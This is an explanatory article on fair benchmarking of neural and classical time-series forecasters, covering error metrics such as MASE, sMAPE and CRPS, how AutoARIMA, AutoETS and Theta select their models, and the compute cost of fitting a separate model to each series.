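# Fair benchmarking of neural and classical time-series forecasters: baseline choice, compute budgets and the cost of fitting one model per series

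## What is being compared, and how are forecasts scored?

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales or a country's quarterly output. Forecasting a time series means estimating the values that come next. Organisations that forecast usually have many series, and they can use classical or neural methods. Classical statistical methods, chiefly ARIMA, exponential smoothing (ETS) and Theta, fit a few parameters to each series separately. Neural forecasters learn one large set of parameters from many series together. A benchmark compares the two by running both on the same past data and measuring how far their forecasts are from what happened later.

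Evaluators compare forecasters on a series collection, a set of time series that are forecast together and often differ in length, frequency and subject. The M4 forecasting competition of 2018 used 100,000 real series (University of Nicosia, *M4 competition*). They ranged from yearly series with 13 observations to daily ones with almost ten thousand (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019, *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*). Two newer collections are used mainly to test neural models. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) contains 144,000 series from 23 datasets. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, each consisting of a dataset and the rules for forecasting and scoring it.

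A forecast's origin is the last time point whose data the model may use, and its horizon is the length of the following period that the model must predict. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) distinguishes two ways of placing the origin. A fixed-origin test uses one origin per series. A rolling-origin evaluation keeps the horizon constant and moves the origin forward, so a monthly series that ends in December 2025 could yield three twelve-month tests, with origins in December 2022, 2023 and 2024. The evaluator may refit the model to the longer history at each new origin.

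The extra origins matter because a method can score unusually well on one stretch of time. When Castle and colleagues moved the origin through the last dozen observations of yearly competition series, the ranking of simple methods changed from one stretch to another. Rolling the origin also multiplies the work, so benchmarks limit the number of origins. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 for datasets with fewer than ten series, up to ten for datasets of 10 to 2,000 series, and one for anything larger. Test data at one origin become training data at the next, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that careless handling lets information about the future slip into training.

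### Local, global and pretrained models

A local model has a separate set of parameters estimated for each series, while a global model has one set estimated across many series. If $x^i$ is the history of series $i$, the local forecast is $F(x^i;\theta^i)$ and the global forecast is $F(x^i;\theta)$. A pretrained model, or time-series foundation model, is a global model that its developers trained in advance on a large corpus. Users can apply it zero-shot, which means forecasting a series without any training on that series' dataset.

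*GIFT-Eval* compares all three arrangements in one results table. Aksu and colleagues applied statistical models directly to each series' history, trained a separate instance of every deep learning model on each dataset, and used the pretrained models with their published parameters unchanged. The zero-shot condition is hard to enforce because a model's training corpus may already include public test data, a problem known as leakage. Shchur and colleagues rely on developers' disclosures to identify leakage. According to these disclosures, training data overlap with 28 of the benchmark's 100 tasks for the pretrained model Moirai-2.0 and with none for Chronos-2.

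"Local" and "global" describe only how a model's parameters are estimated. A small neural network trained on each series separately is a local model, and a linear regression on past values can be either local or global. Moretti, Cini and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting?*, ran the same linear model both ways on four datasets. On 21 weather variables, which measure different physical quantities, separate parameters cut the mean squared error from 0.174 to 0.144. On 862 road sensors, which all measure the same thing, shared parameters did better, at 0.410 against 0.426. Local fitting was slightly better on electricity use (0.134 against 0.140), and the two were nearly tied on solar power.

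Many networks mix the two, with mostly shared parameters and a few that belong to each series. These hybrids can confuse a comparison, because differences in error that come from the series-specific parameters can be mistaken for effects of the architecture. When Moretti and colleagues removed the series-specific parameters from TimeMixer, a published neural architecture, its error on the electricity data rose from 0.151 to 0.180. The same change to a plain transformer reduced its error on the road data from 0.417 to 0.392.

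Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that a global method, which fits one function to all series, can produce the same forecasts as a local method, which fits a separate function to each. A local method must return identical forecasts for identical histories, so a single function that maps each whole history to its forecast can reproduce them all. This guarantee does not hold if the function takes only a recent window as input, since two series can share a window and differ before it. They also show that the upper bound on the gap between training and test error, a measure of overfitting, rises with the number of functions a method could have chosen. That number grows with every added series for local methods but stays constant for a global method. By this measure, exponential smoothing fitted to each series of a moderately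 large collection is more complex than a single network with thousands of parameters. The bound does not show which method will forecast better, because a global model can have a small gap and still fit badly.

### Measuring the error

The usual yardstick is a forecast that needs no fitting. The naive forecast repeats the last observation. Seasonal naive repeats the last full cycle, so that next March's forecast is last March's value. With $m$ for the seasonal period (12 for monthly data with a yearly cycle), $T$ for the origin and $h$ for the number of steps ahead,

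$$\hat y_{T+h}=y_{T+h-m\lceil h/m\rceil}.$$

The naive forecast is the best one possible when a series is a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise. Hewamalage and colleagues note that stock prices and wind speeds are close to random walks, and that any apparent gain over the naive forecast on a true random walk is due to chance.

Errors in a mixed collection come in different units, so an evaluator has to rescale them before averaging. Percentages are the obvious choice and a poor one. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed with ordinary series, among them stock returns and the sales of a lubricant, that percentage errors become infinite or undefined when the data contain zeros. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which divides the forecast error by the error of a naive method on the history.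 In the seasonal form now common,

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}\right|,\qquad a=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|,$$

where $H$ is the horizon. A MASE of 2 means that the forecast errors are twice as large as the typical change from one season to the same season a cycle later. It does not mean that the model did twice as badly as seasonal naive over the test period, because the denominator comes from the past, and the test period may be harder. MASE has a blind spot of its own: the denominator is zero for a series that repeats exactly.

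The M4 organisers combined MASE with a percentage measure, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{(|y_{T+h}|+|\hat y_{T+h}|)/2}.$$

In spite of its name it favours forecasts that are too high, as Castle and colleagues point out. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%. The competition's ranking used the overall weighted average,

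$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right),$$

in which Naive2 is the naive forecast with an adjustment for seasonality. The organisers' own description, which Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, reproduce, makes the order of operations clear: average each error over all 100,000 series first, then divide by the Naive2 average, once, at the end.

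Those measures judge a single predicted value. Many users want a range, and a probabilistic forecast supplies quantiles: the 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. The quantile loss scores a forecast $\hat y^{(q)}$ of the quantile at level $q$ as

$$\rho_q\left(y,\hat y^{(q)}\right)=2\max\left\{q\left(y-\hat y^{(q)}\right),\,(1-q)\left(\hat y^{(q)}-y\right)\right\}.$$

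At level 0.9, an outcome ten units above the forecast costs 18 and an outcome ten units below costs 2, which pushes an honest forecaster towards the right level. At level 0.5 the loss is simply the absolute error; that is the reason for the factor of 2. Averaging the loss over every level from 0 to 1 gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_0^1\rho_q\left(y,\hat y^{(q)}\right)dq.$$

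Benchmarks approximate the integral with a few quantile levels. Shchur and colleagues use nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and divide the loss by the same $a$ as in MASE to get the scaled quantile loss. The more common weighted quantile loss pools errors in their original units, so series with large values count for more.

A forecaster's rank can depend heavily on the measure used. In the air-quality results of *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark of twelve forecasters, the pretrained model Toto ranks last by root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors heavy weight, but first by continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). ARIMA ranks fourth by RMSE and eighth by CRPS.

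### From many errors to one number

To summarise a whole benchmark, evaluators divide each model's error on a task by the error of a fixed baseline, usually seasonal naive, and average the ratios. With $E_r$ for the model's error on task $r$, $B_r$ for the baseline's error and $R$ tasks, the skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the ratios:

$$S=1-\exp\left(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\frac{E_r}{B_r}\right).$$

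A skill score of 0.2, or 20%, means that the model's error is typically a fifth lower than the baseline's. Shchur and colleagues also limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so that one extreme result cannot dominate the score.

Take two half-yearly series, so that $m=2$, with a horizon of two steps.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| History | 100, 200, 110, 190, 120, 200 | 4, 8, 5, 7, 4, 8 |
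| Average change over one cycle ($a$) | 10 | 1 |
| Actual outcome | 130, 220 | 5, 8 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 120, 200 | 4, 8 |
| Seasonal naive: mean error, MASE | 15, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Model's forecast | 124, 214 | 6, 7 |
| Model: mean error, MASE | 6, 0.6 | 1, 1.0 |
| Model's MASE ÷ seasonal naive's MASE | 0.4 | 2.0 |

If each series is a separate task, the geometric mean of the ratios 0.4 and 2.0 is 0.894, and the skill score is 10.6%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.2, which makes the model look 20% worse than seasonal naive. But if the roles are swapped, the ratios become 2.5 and 0.5, their arithmetic mean is 1.5, and seasonal naive looks 50% worse than the model. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. *It's TIME* (2026), another benchmark of pretrained models, explains that a model twice as good as the baseline on one task and half as good on another scores the same as the baseline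 under the geometric mean.

The same forecasts can also score differently depending on how the errors are grouped and averaged. If both series are in one dataset and MASE is averaged within it first, the model scores 0.8 against the baseline's 1.0, a skill score of 20%. If the raw errors are averaged instead, series A's larger errors dominate, and the model's average error is 3.5 against 7.75, an improvement of 55%.

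The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tasks and all other models, counting a tie as half a win. It puts models in the same order as their average rank. It does not measure the size of each win, and it changes when someone adds a new model to the comparison.

When every series counts equally, the most common kinds of series largely determine the result. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of M4, while its 414 hourly series make up 0.4%. *GIFT-Eval* instead gives equal weight to each combination of dataset, frequency and horizon. Economic and financial series are 69% of its series but only 6 of its 55 pairs of dataset and frequency. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) shows in an analysis of the scores that this scheme favors pairs with more horizons. 34 of the pairs have one horizon and 21 have three, so those 21 supply 63 of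 the 97 equally weighted cases.

Task weighting can also change which family ranks higher. When all 100 *fev-bench* tasks count equally, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network trained on each dataset, has a win rate of 51.4% on scaled quantile loss, compared with 45.5% for an ensemble of local statistical models. Shchur and colleagues also weighted six frequency groups equally, which raises the nine quarterly and yearly tasks to a sixth of the total. The ensemble's win rate then rose to 52.7% and the network's fell to 45.5%, although the network kept the better skill score. They call the ranking nearly identical under both schemes. That is fair for the pretrained models, which stay well ahead, but it understates the change in how statistical models compare with networks trained on the dataset.

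The choice of average can change which method ranks first. Egrioglu and Fildes recomputed the M4 ranking using medians across series instead of means, which a few very large errors dominate. First place passed from a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, which scored 0.8048, to a weighted combination of mostly statistical methods, which scored 0.8037. Such a small margin is better evidence that first place is fragile than that either method is superior.

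### Why accuracy alone does not settle the comparison

None of these formulas accounts for computation, which the two families do at different times. A local model is fitted when the forecast is due. Forecasting 100,000 series at ten origins takes a million separate fits if the user refits at each origin. A network trained on the target collection needs one long training run before its first forecast, and perhaps another at each origin. With a pretrained model, the developers did the heavy computation months earlier, and the user only runs the model. Shchur and colleagues report median times per 100 series of 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2 on a graphics processor, 147 seconds for the statistical ensemble on a 16-core machine and 829 seconds for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. These times include training and forecasting within the benchmark, but not the pretraining of Chronos-2.

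Requiring local and pretrained models to use the same data does not remove the imbalance between them. A local model can learn only from the series it forecasts, which in M4 may contain 13 observations, whereas the pretraining corpus that accompanies *GIFT-Eval* contains about 230 billion. Without that corpus, the pretrained model would not exist. Allowing the same time is also problematic because the comparison depends on when timing starts. Timing from the user's forecast request leaves out pretraining, while timing from the first training step counts all of it against a user with a dozen series, even though thousands of others share the model.

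## How do ARIMA, ETS and Theta fit themselves to each series?

Nobody can pick a model by hand for each of 100,000 series, so software has to choose each model's form and parameters from the history of that one series. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, described one procedure for doing this with ARIMA and another for exponential smoothing. They had in mind businesses that forecast a thousand or more product lines every month, often with no one on staff who knows time series models. The AutoARIMA and AutoETS functions in current forecasting libraries follow these two procedures. Theta leaves much less to choose because its form is nearly fixed in advance.

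### ARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. Autoregressive terms predict a value from earlier values, and moving-average terms predict it from earlier forecast errors. "Integrated" means that the model describes changes in the series, from which the forecaster adds back up to the original level. The seasonal form, ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$, is

$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B)^d(1-B^m)^D\,y_t=c+\Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

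The symbol $B$ shifts a series back one step, so $(1-B)y_t=y_t-y_{t-1}$ is the change since last month and $(1-B^{12})y_t$ is the change since the same month last year. The polynomials $\phi$ and $\theta$ hold $p$ autoregressive and $q$ moving-average coefficients, while $\Phi$ and $\Theta$ hold $P$ and $Q$ coefficients at multiples of the seasonal period $m$. The constant is $c$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is unpredictable noise. Written out, the monthly model ARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$ is

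$$y_t=y_{t-1}+y_{t-12}-y_{t-13}+\varepsilon_t+\theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1}+\Theta_1\varepsilon_{t-12}+\theta_1\Theta_1\varepsilon_{t-13}.$$

Its forecast for March starts from February's value, adds last year's change from February to March, and corrects for recent errors. It has only two coefficients to estimate.

Once the six orders are known, estimating the coefficients is a routine maximum-likelihood problem. Choosing the orders is harder. Hyndman and Khandakar use statistical tests to choose the differencing orders, $d$ and $D$, and an information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, to choose the other four. The criterion cannot be used to choose $d$ and $D$ because the likelihood is calculated on the differenced data, so criterion values are not comparable between models with different $d$ or $D$.

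Hyndman and Khandakar choose $d$ with the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that the series keeps returning to a stable level. If the test rejects that hypothesis, they difference the series and test again until the result is not significant. Most such tests take as their null hypothesis that the series needs differencing, which biases them towards more of it. Hyndman and Khandakar wanted as little differencing as possible, arguing that too much harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals, though they cite the econometrician David Hendry for a contrary view.

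The 2008 procedure chose $D$, the number of seasonal differences, by testing whether the seasonal pattern changes over time. The current default in R instead measures how strong the seasonality is, according to R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series*. The model chosen can therefore depend on the software version. For 240 months of overseas visitors to Australia, the 2008 paper reports ARIMA$(1,1,1)(2,0,0)_{12}$ with drift, while *forecast*, an updated version of the same paper, reports ARIMA$(1,0,1)(0,1,2)_{12}$ with drift. The newer software takes a seasonal difference and the older did not, which is consistent with the change in the seasonal test.

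With the differencing fixed, the software compares candidates by the corrected Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AICc}=-2\log L+2k+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n^*-k-1},$$

where $L$ is the maximised likelihood, $k$ the number of estimated parameters including the noise variance, and $n^*=n-d-mD$ the number of observations left after differencing. Lower is better. The 2008 paper used the plain AIC, which lacks the last term. That term hardly matters for a long series, but it grows quickly as $k$ approaches $n^*$, and in a short series it can decide the result.

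The search over $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$ is stepwise. It begins with four candidates: a model with orders $(2,d,2)(1,D,1)$, one with no autoregressive or moving-average terms, one with a seasonal and a non-seasonal autoregressive term, and one with a seasonal and a non-seasonal moving-average term. The best of them becomes the current model. The software then tries neighbours, which raise or lower $p$, $q$, $P$ or $Q$ by one, change $p$ and $q$ together or $P$ and $Q$ together, or add or remove the constant. The original paper allows up to thirteen such variations and the updated one seventeen. As soon as a neighbour has a lower AICc, it becomes the current model, before the software tries the rest. The search stops when no untried neighbour improves on the current model or, in the present code, Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R* (2026), after 94 fits.

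The code rules out some candidates by giving them an infinite AICc. It does this when a model's polynomial roots lie too close to the boundary where the model becomes unstable, or when the optimiser fails to fit the model. Hyndman and Khandakar reasoned that a model that is difficult to fit is probably a poor one for the data. In the trace that *Forecasting Models* prints for a monthly price series, the first candidate scores infinity. A usable model always remains, because the candidate without autoregressive or moving-average terms has no roots to check.

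### One monthly series, candidate by candidate

R includes a standard example series of monthly accidental deaths in the United States from 1973 to 1978. It has 72 observations, a strong summer peak and a level that shifts from year to year. The R Project's *test arima* (2024), a script for checking a related forecasting package, confirms that the automatic tests choose one seasonal and one ordinary difference. The two differences leave $72-1-12=59$ observations. Because the data have been differenced twice, the procedure allows no constant.

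The table lists the candidates in the order the code fits them. The penalty is the part of the AICc that depends on the number of parameters.

| Fit | Candidate | Coefficients | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,1,2)(1,1,1) | 6 | 16.2 |
| 2 | (0,1,0)(0,1,0) | 0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | (1,1,0)(1,1,0) | 2 | 6.4 |
| 4 | (0,1,1)(0,1,1) | 2 | 6.4 |
| 5 | (0,1,1)(0,1,0) | 1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | (0,1,1)(1,1,1) | 3 | 8.7 |
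| 7 | (0,1,1)(0,1,2) | 3 | 8.7 |
| 8 | (0,1,1)(1,1,0) | 2 | 6.4 |
| 9 | (0,1,1)(1,1,2) | 4 | 11.1 |
| 10 | (0,1,0)(0,1,1) | 1 | 4.2 |
| 11 | (1,1,1)(0,1,1) | 3 | 8.7 |
| 12 | (0,1,2)(0,1,1) | 3 | 8.7 |
| 13 | (1,1,0)(0,1,1) | 2 | 6.4 |
| 14 | (1,1,2)(0,1,1) | 4 | 11.1 |

Fits 1 to 4 are the starting candidates. The fourth has the lowest AICc, about 857, compared with about 874 for the model with no coefficients. Fits 5 to 9 vary its seasonal orders and fits 10 to 14 vary its non-seasonal ones. None has a lower AICc, so the fourth candidate remains the best. On the next pass, the code has no permitted neighbours left to fit, so it stops after 14 fits.

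The autocorrelations of the differenced series explain why no nearby model is better. They are about −0.36 at a lag of one month and −0.33 at twelve months, and the two moving-average coefficients capture those two features. Dropping either coefficient lowers the penalty by 2.2 points but raises $-2\log L$ by more than that. At lags of two and 24 months the autocorrelations are only about −0.1, so a third coefficient has little left to explain, and it would have to lower $-2\log L$ by more than 2.3 to offset its added penalty.

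### Stepwise and exhaustive search

An exhaustive search fits every combination of orders within set limits. R's defaults allow $p$ and $q$ up to 5 and $P$ and $Q$ up to 2, with all four summing to at most 5. That gives 96 combinations, before any choice about a constant, so the deaths series would need 96 fits instead of 14. R's documentation recommends the exhaustive search for someone with a single series and time to spare, and the stepwise search for many series.

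The exhaustive search leaves out some models that the stepwise search can reach, because only the exhaustive search limits the sum of the orders. That limit excludes even the first stepwise candidate, whose orders add up to 6. The two searches often select similar models. *Chapter 11 Code*, a set of worked R examples, runs both on monthly US natural gas consumption. The default stepwise search returns ARIMA$(2,1,1)(2,1,1)_{12}$ with an AICc of 2600.2, and the exhaustive search returns ARIMA$(1,1,1)(2,1,1)_{12}$ with an AICc of 2598.3.

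That gap of 1.9 probably comes from approximate likelihoods rather than the stepwise search. By default, R ranks candidates by an approximate likelihood to save time when a series has more than 150 observations, as this one does. The exhaustive run used exact likelihoods. A stepwise search using them would also have tried the better model and moved to it, because it is an immediate neighbour of the one chosen.

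Having to select ARIMA orders from the data can reduce accuracy more than the choice of search method does. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes to compare classical methods with the pretrained model TimesFM-3. On 24-observation series from three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, AutoARIMA's error was 9.9% to 13.9% higher than that of an ARIMA model given the true orders. Even an exhaustive search cannot reliably identify the orders from so few observations.

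### Exponential smoothing

ETS stands for error, trend and season. An ETS model keeps a running estimate of the series' level and, if needed, of its trend and seasonal pattern, and revises them after each observation. The trend and the season can each be absent, additive or multiplicative, and either kind of trend can be damped so that it flattens out over the horizon. These options give fifteen methods, each of which can have additive or multiplicative errors, making thirty models.

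In the fully additive model, ETS(A,A,A), $\ell_t$ is the level, $b_t$ the growth per step and $s_t$ the seasonal effect:

$$\begin{aligned}
y_t&=\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+s_{t-m}+\varepsilon_t,\\
\ell_t&=\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+\alpha\varepsilon_t,\\
b_t&=b_{t-1}+\beta\varepsilon_t,\\
s_t&=s_{t-m}+\gamma\varepsilon_t.
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the level is 100, the growth 2 and last March's seasonal effect 10. The forecast for this March is 112. If the outcome is 117, the error is 5, and with $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.2$ the new level is 104, the growth 2.5 and the March effect 11. Forecasts further ahead extend the latest growth in a straight line and reuse the latest seasonal effects:

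$$\hat y_{T+h}=\ell_T+h\,b_T+s_{T-m+h_m},\qquad h_m=\big((h-1)\bmod m\big)+1.$$

The smoothing parameters control how quickly older observations lose weight. With $\gamma=0$ the seasonal pattern never changes. With no trend, no season and $\alpha=1$, the forecast is the naive one.

AutoETS fits every model suited to the series and keeps the one with the lowest information criterion, AIC in the 2008 paper and AICc in current software. The list of models is short enough that it needs no stepwise search. Only the six models with no multiplicative component can handle a series containing zeros or negative values, and R leaves out multiplicative trends by default, according to the updated paper. For each model, an optimiser estimates the smoothing parameters together with the starting level, growth and seasonal effects. Older programs set the starting values by rule of thumb, but Hyndman and Khandakar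 report that estimating them often improves the forecasts substantially.

Those starting values count as parameters, which AICc penalizes heavily in short series. A monthly ETS(A,A,A) model has three smoothing parameters, a starting level and growth, eleven free seasonal effects and a noise variance, 17 in all. With 24 observations, its AICc penalty is 136, against 7.2 for simple exponential smoothing, which has neither trend nor season. AICc would select the seasonal model only if its residual variance were more than 200 times smaller. Ebrahim and colleagues generated series from this kind of process and fitted AutoETS to two years of each. AutoETS never selected a seasonal model, and its mean MASE was 3.03, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive.

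AutoARIMA has a similar restriction. Its R code allows a seasonal difference only with more than two full cycles of data, and a seasonal coefficient only with at least three. On two-year series from a seasonal ARIMA process, AutoARIMA's error was 2.2 times that of the best method in the comparison. Seasonal naive has nothing to estimate, so it avoids this problem.

Numerical optimisation is another weak point, because two programs that implement the same equations and criterion can still produce baselines of very different strength. On 96-month series from the same ARIMA process, AutoETS in the Python library StatsForecast had a mean MASE of 2.41, while R's version had 1.04. Ebrahim and colleagues traced the difference to the Python optimiser, which returned a seasonal smoothing parameter near zero where R's returned a high one.

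ARIMA and ETS overlap, but neither contains the other. Every linear ETS model is a special case of ARIMA, and simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as ARIMA(0,1,1). ETS models with multiplicative components have no ARIMA equivalent. They suit series whose fluctuations grow with their level, which ARIMA can handle only after a transformation such as taking logarithms. All ETS models assume that the level can drift without limit, so ARIMA better suits a series that keeps returning to a fixed mean.

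Having more candidate models does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. On the M3 competition data, exponential smoothing was more accurate for seasonal series and ARIMA for yearly ones. Hyndman has suggested that ARIMA's many seasonal candidates hurt it by making selection more uncertain. This is speculation, but it is consistent with the simulated series, where order selection reduced accuracy. Forecasters cannot use the AICc to choose between the two families for a given series, because their likelihoods are not comparable. They have to compare the models on held-out data or average their forecasts.

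### Theta

Theta first removes any seasonal pattern, then splits what remains into lines with more or less curvature than the data. If $x_t$ is the seasonally adjusted series and $L_t=a+bt$ the straight line fitted to it by least squares, the theta line is

$$Z_t(\theta)=\theta x_t+(1-\theta)L_t.$$

*The Theta Method* (2020), a set of lecture slides, defines the same theta line through second differences, which measure local curvature. The line's second differences are $\theta$ times those of the data. Setting $\theta=0$ removes all curvature and leaves the trend $L_t$, while $\theta=2$ doubles the curvature and places each point twice as far from the trend as it was in the data. The standard method extends the $\theta=0$ line straight ahead, forecasts the $\theta=2$ line by simple exponential smoothing, averages the two forecasts, and then restores the seasonal pattern.

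The original description took several pages of algebra. Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, showed that the forecasts are equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift, that is, with a constant amount added at each step. The equivalence follows because exponential smoothing is a linear operation. Smoothing $2x_t-L_t$ gives twice the smoothed data minus the smoothed trend line, and a smoothed straight line lags behind the line itself by a known amount. If smoothing starts from the first observation, averaging with the extended trend leaves

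$$\hat x_{T+h}=\ell_T+\frac{b}{2}\left(h-1+\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^T}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $\ell_T$ is the smoothed level of the adjusted series. The drift is half the slope of the fitted line. If a long series has been rising by 2 a month and its smoothed level is 100, then with $\alpha=0.5$ the forecast is 102 for the next month and 113 for the twelfth, a rise of 1 a month. Theta therefore assumes that trends continue at half strength, whatever the series. The only parameters are the smoothing constant and starting level, plus the fitted line, so there is little to select and little that a short series can upset.

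*Models for optimising the theta method and their relationship to state space models* relaxes the two fixed choices. Rearranging the definition of the theta line gives

$$x_t=\left(1-\frac1\theta\right)L_t+\frac1\theta Z_t(\theta),$$

so any $\theta$ of at least 1 implies its own weights for recombining the lines. At $\theta=2$ the weights are equal, at $\theta=1$ the trend drops out and simple exponential smoothing remains, and larger values give the trend more weight. The Dynamic Optimised Theta Model estimates $\theta$ from each series and revises the long-run line as observations arrive, instead of fitting it once to the whole history.

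Both versions of Theta adjust for seasonality outside the model. In R, the software tests for seasonality and, if it finds any, divides the series by fixed monthly factors from a classical decomposition, as R Documentation's *Theta method* describes. Fixed factors fail when the seasonal pattern drifts. On Ebrahim and colleagues' seasonal ARIMA series, which have drifting patterns, Theta's mean MASE rose from 1.94 with 48 observations to 4.16 with 200, because the factors from a longer history averaged over more outdated patterns. The seasonal naive method's mean MASE stayed between 1.0 and 1.06. The dynamic optimised version of Theta failed in the same way because it improves only how the trend is modelled.

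### What the models leave out

In these standard forms, all three methods allow only one seasonal period. Hourly electricity demand has a daily cycle of 24 observations and a weekly cycle of 168, so a forecaster has to choose one or remove the other beforehand. Setting $m=168$ captures a daily pattern that repeats within the week, but an additive ETS model then has 167 free seasonal starting values. The period must also be a whole number, so R's ARIMA code rounds the number of weeks in a year, about 52.18, to 52.

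ARIMA can take external drivers such as prices, holidays or temperature by fitting a regression on them and modelling the regression's errors as an ARIMA process. *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models* uses this method to estimate how an Australian rule against refills changed the dispensing of quetiapine, an antipsychotic medicine, over 48 months. In forecasting, the driver's future values must either be known in advance, like holiday dates, or be forecast themselves, like temperature. The ETS and Theta equations above have no term for external variables, and AutoARIMA uses such variables only if someone supplies them.

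On simulated series with a sudden jump in level, the classical methods' 80% prediction intervals were too wide, containing 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes, because the jump inflated the estimated noise. When growth levels off towards a ceiling, a linear drift overshoots. AutoARIMA had its worst result outside the two-year series on this kind of growth, with an error 1.62 times that of the best method.

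Intermittent demand, with many zeros between occasional sales, breaks the assumption of roughly normal errors. Croston's method, which Hyndman and Khandakar's package includes, smooths the sizes of the non-zero sales and the gaps between them separately, and forecasts their ratio. Its advantage over AutoARIMA for point forecasts can be small. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated demand that was zero in 70% of periods. AutoARIMA's scaled root mean squared error was 0.698 to 0.765, depending on the series' length, compared with 0.694 to 0.763 for a corrected Croston method. AutoARIMA was worse at forecasting the range of outcomes, because normal errors give some probability to negative sales. Its scaled quantile loss was 0.341 to 0.380, compared with 0.282 to 0.314 for a forecast that simply used the deciles of past demand. The simulated sales were independent from one period to the next, which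 favours that simple rule.

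## When does fitting one model per series become too expensive?

The cost of fitting local models is a product of four numbers. With $N$ series, $K$ forecast origins, $M$ candidate models per series and an average time $c$ for each fit, the total is

$$C_{\text{local}}=N\,K\,M\,c,$$

provided that the forecaster repeats the whole search at every origin. The stepwise search took 14 fits on the series of accidental deaths. For 100,000 such series at 20 origins, it would take 28 million fits, and the exhaustive search would take 192 million.

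The time for one fit is also a product. To estimate a model's coefficients, an optimiser tries many sets of values and works through the entire history to calculate the likelihood of each set. If it tries $J$ sets on a history of $T$ observations, and each observation takes time $s$ to process, then

$$c=J\,T\,s.$$

Doubling the length of a history therefore roughly doubles the time it takes to fit. For exponential smoothing and Theta, $s$ is tiny and hardly varies between series, but for seasonal ARIMA it depends heavily on the length of the seasonal cycle.

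### Long seasonal periods

ARIMA software usually calculates the likelihood with a Kalman filter, which goes through the series one observation at a time. At each step the filter keeps a state vector, a list of numbers that holds everything from the past that still affects the forecasts. A seasonal model needs a list at least one cycle long, because each month of the past year bears on a month still to come. RAPIDS's *ARIMA*, the documentation of a library that fits these models on graphics processors (GPUs), gives the list's length for differenced data as

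$$r=\max(p+mP,\;q+mQ+1).$$

The filter also keeps an $r\times r$ matrix that describes how uncertain the entries are and how their errors are related. Updating this matrix takes at least $r^2$ operations per observation, and about $r^3$ if the software multiplies matrices without skipping the zeros.

For the monthly model ARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$, $r$ is 14 and the matrix has 196 entries. The same model for hourly data with a weekly cycle has $m=168$, so $r$ is 170 and the matrix has 28,900 entries. Each step takes at least 147 times as much computation. Eight cycles are 96 monthly observations but 1,344 hourly ones, so one pass through the history takes about 2,060 times as much computation. If the model's only term is a seasonal autoregressive one, $r$ equals $m$ and the factor for each step is $14^2$, or 196.

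Memory also grows with $r^2$. At eight bytes per entry, storing one such matrix for each of 1,000 series takes 1.6 megabytes in the monthly case and 231 megabytes in the hourly one.

Exponential smoothing has a different problem with long periods. Each step changes only the level, the growth and one seasonal effect, so $s$ stays small. But the optimiser also has to estimate $m-1$ starting seasonal effects, which makes the search slow and unreliable when $m$ is large. Theta removes the seasonal pattern before fitting anything, so its computing time barely depends on the period.

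Because of these costs, common software limits the length of the seasonal period. According to the OTexts textbook section *9.5 Dynamic harmonic regression*, R's exponential smoothing function accepts periods up to 24. Its ARIMA functions accept periods up to 350 but usually run out of memory above about 200. Daily data with a yearly cycle have a period of 365, which exceeds both limits.

The textbook recommends replacing the seasonal terms with a regression on sine and cosine waves, and fitting a non-seasonal ARIMA model to the regression's errors. Ten pairs of waves add 20 regression coefficients, but with $p$ and $q$ at most 5, the state vector has no more than six entries, whatever the period. The forecaster also has to choose the number of pairs. The textbook's example, monthly Australian spending on eating out, uses one ARIMA search for each number of pairs from one to six, and five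 pairs give the lowest AICc. Six searches with a short state vector still take far less computation than one with a state vector of 170 entries.

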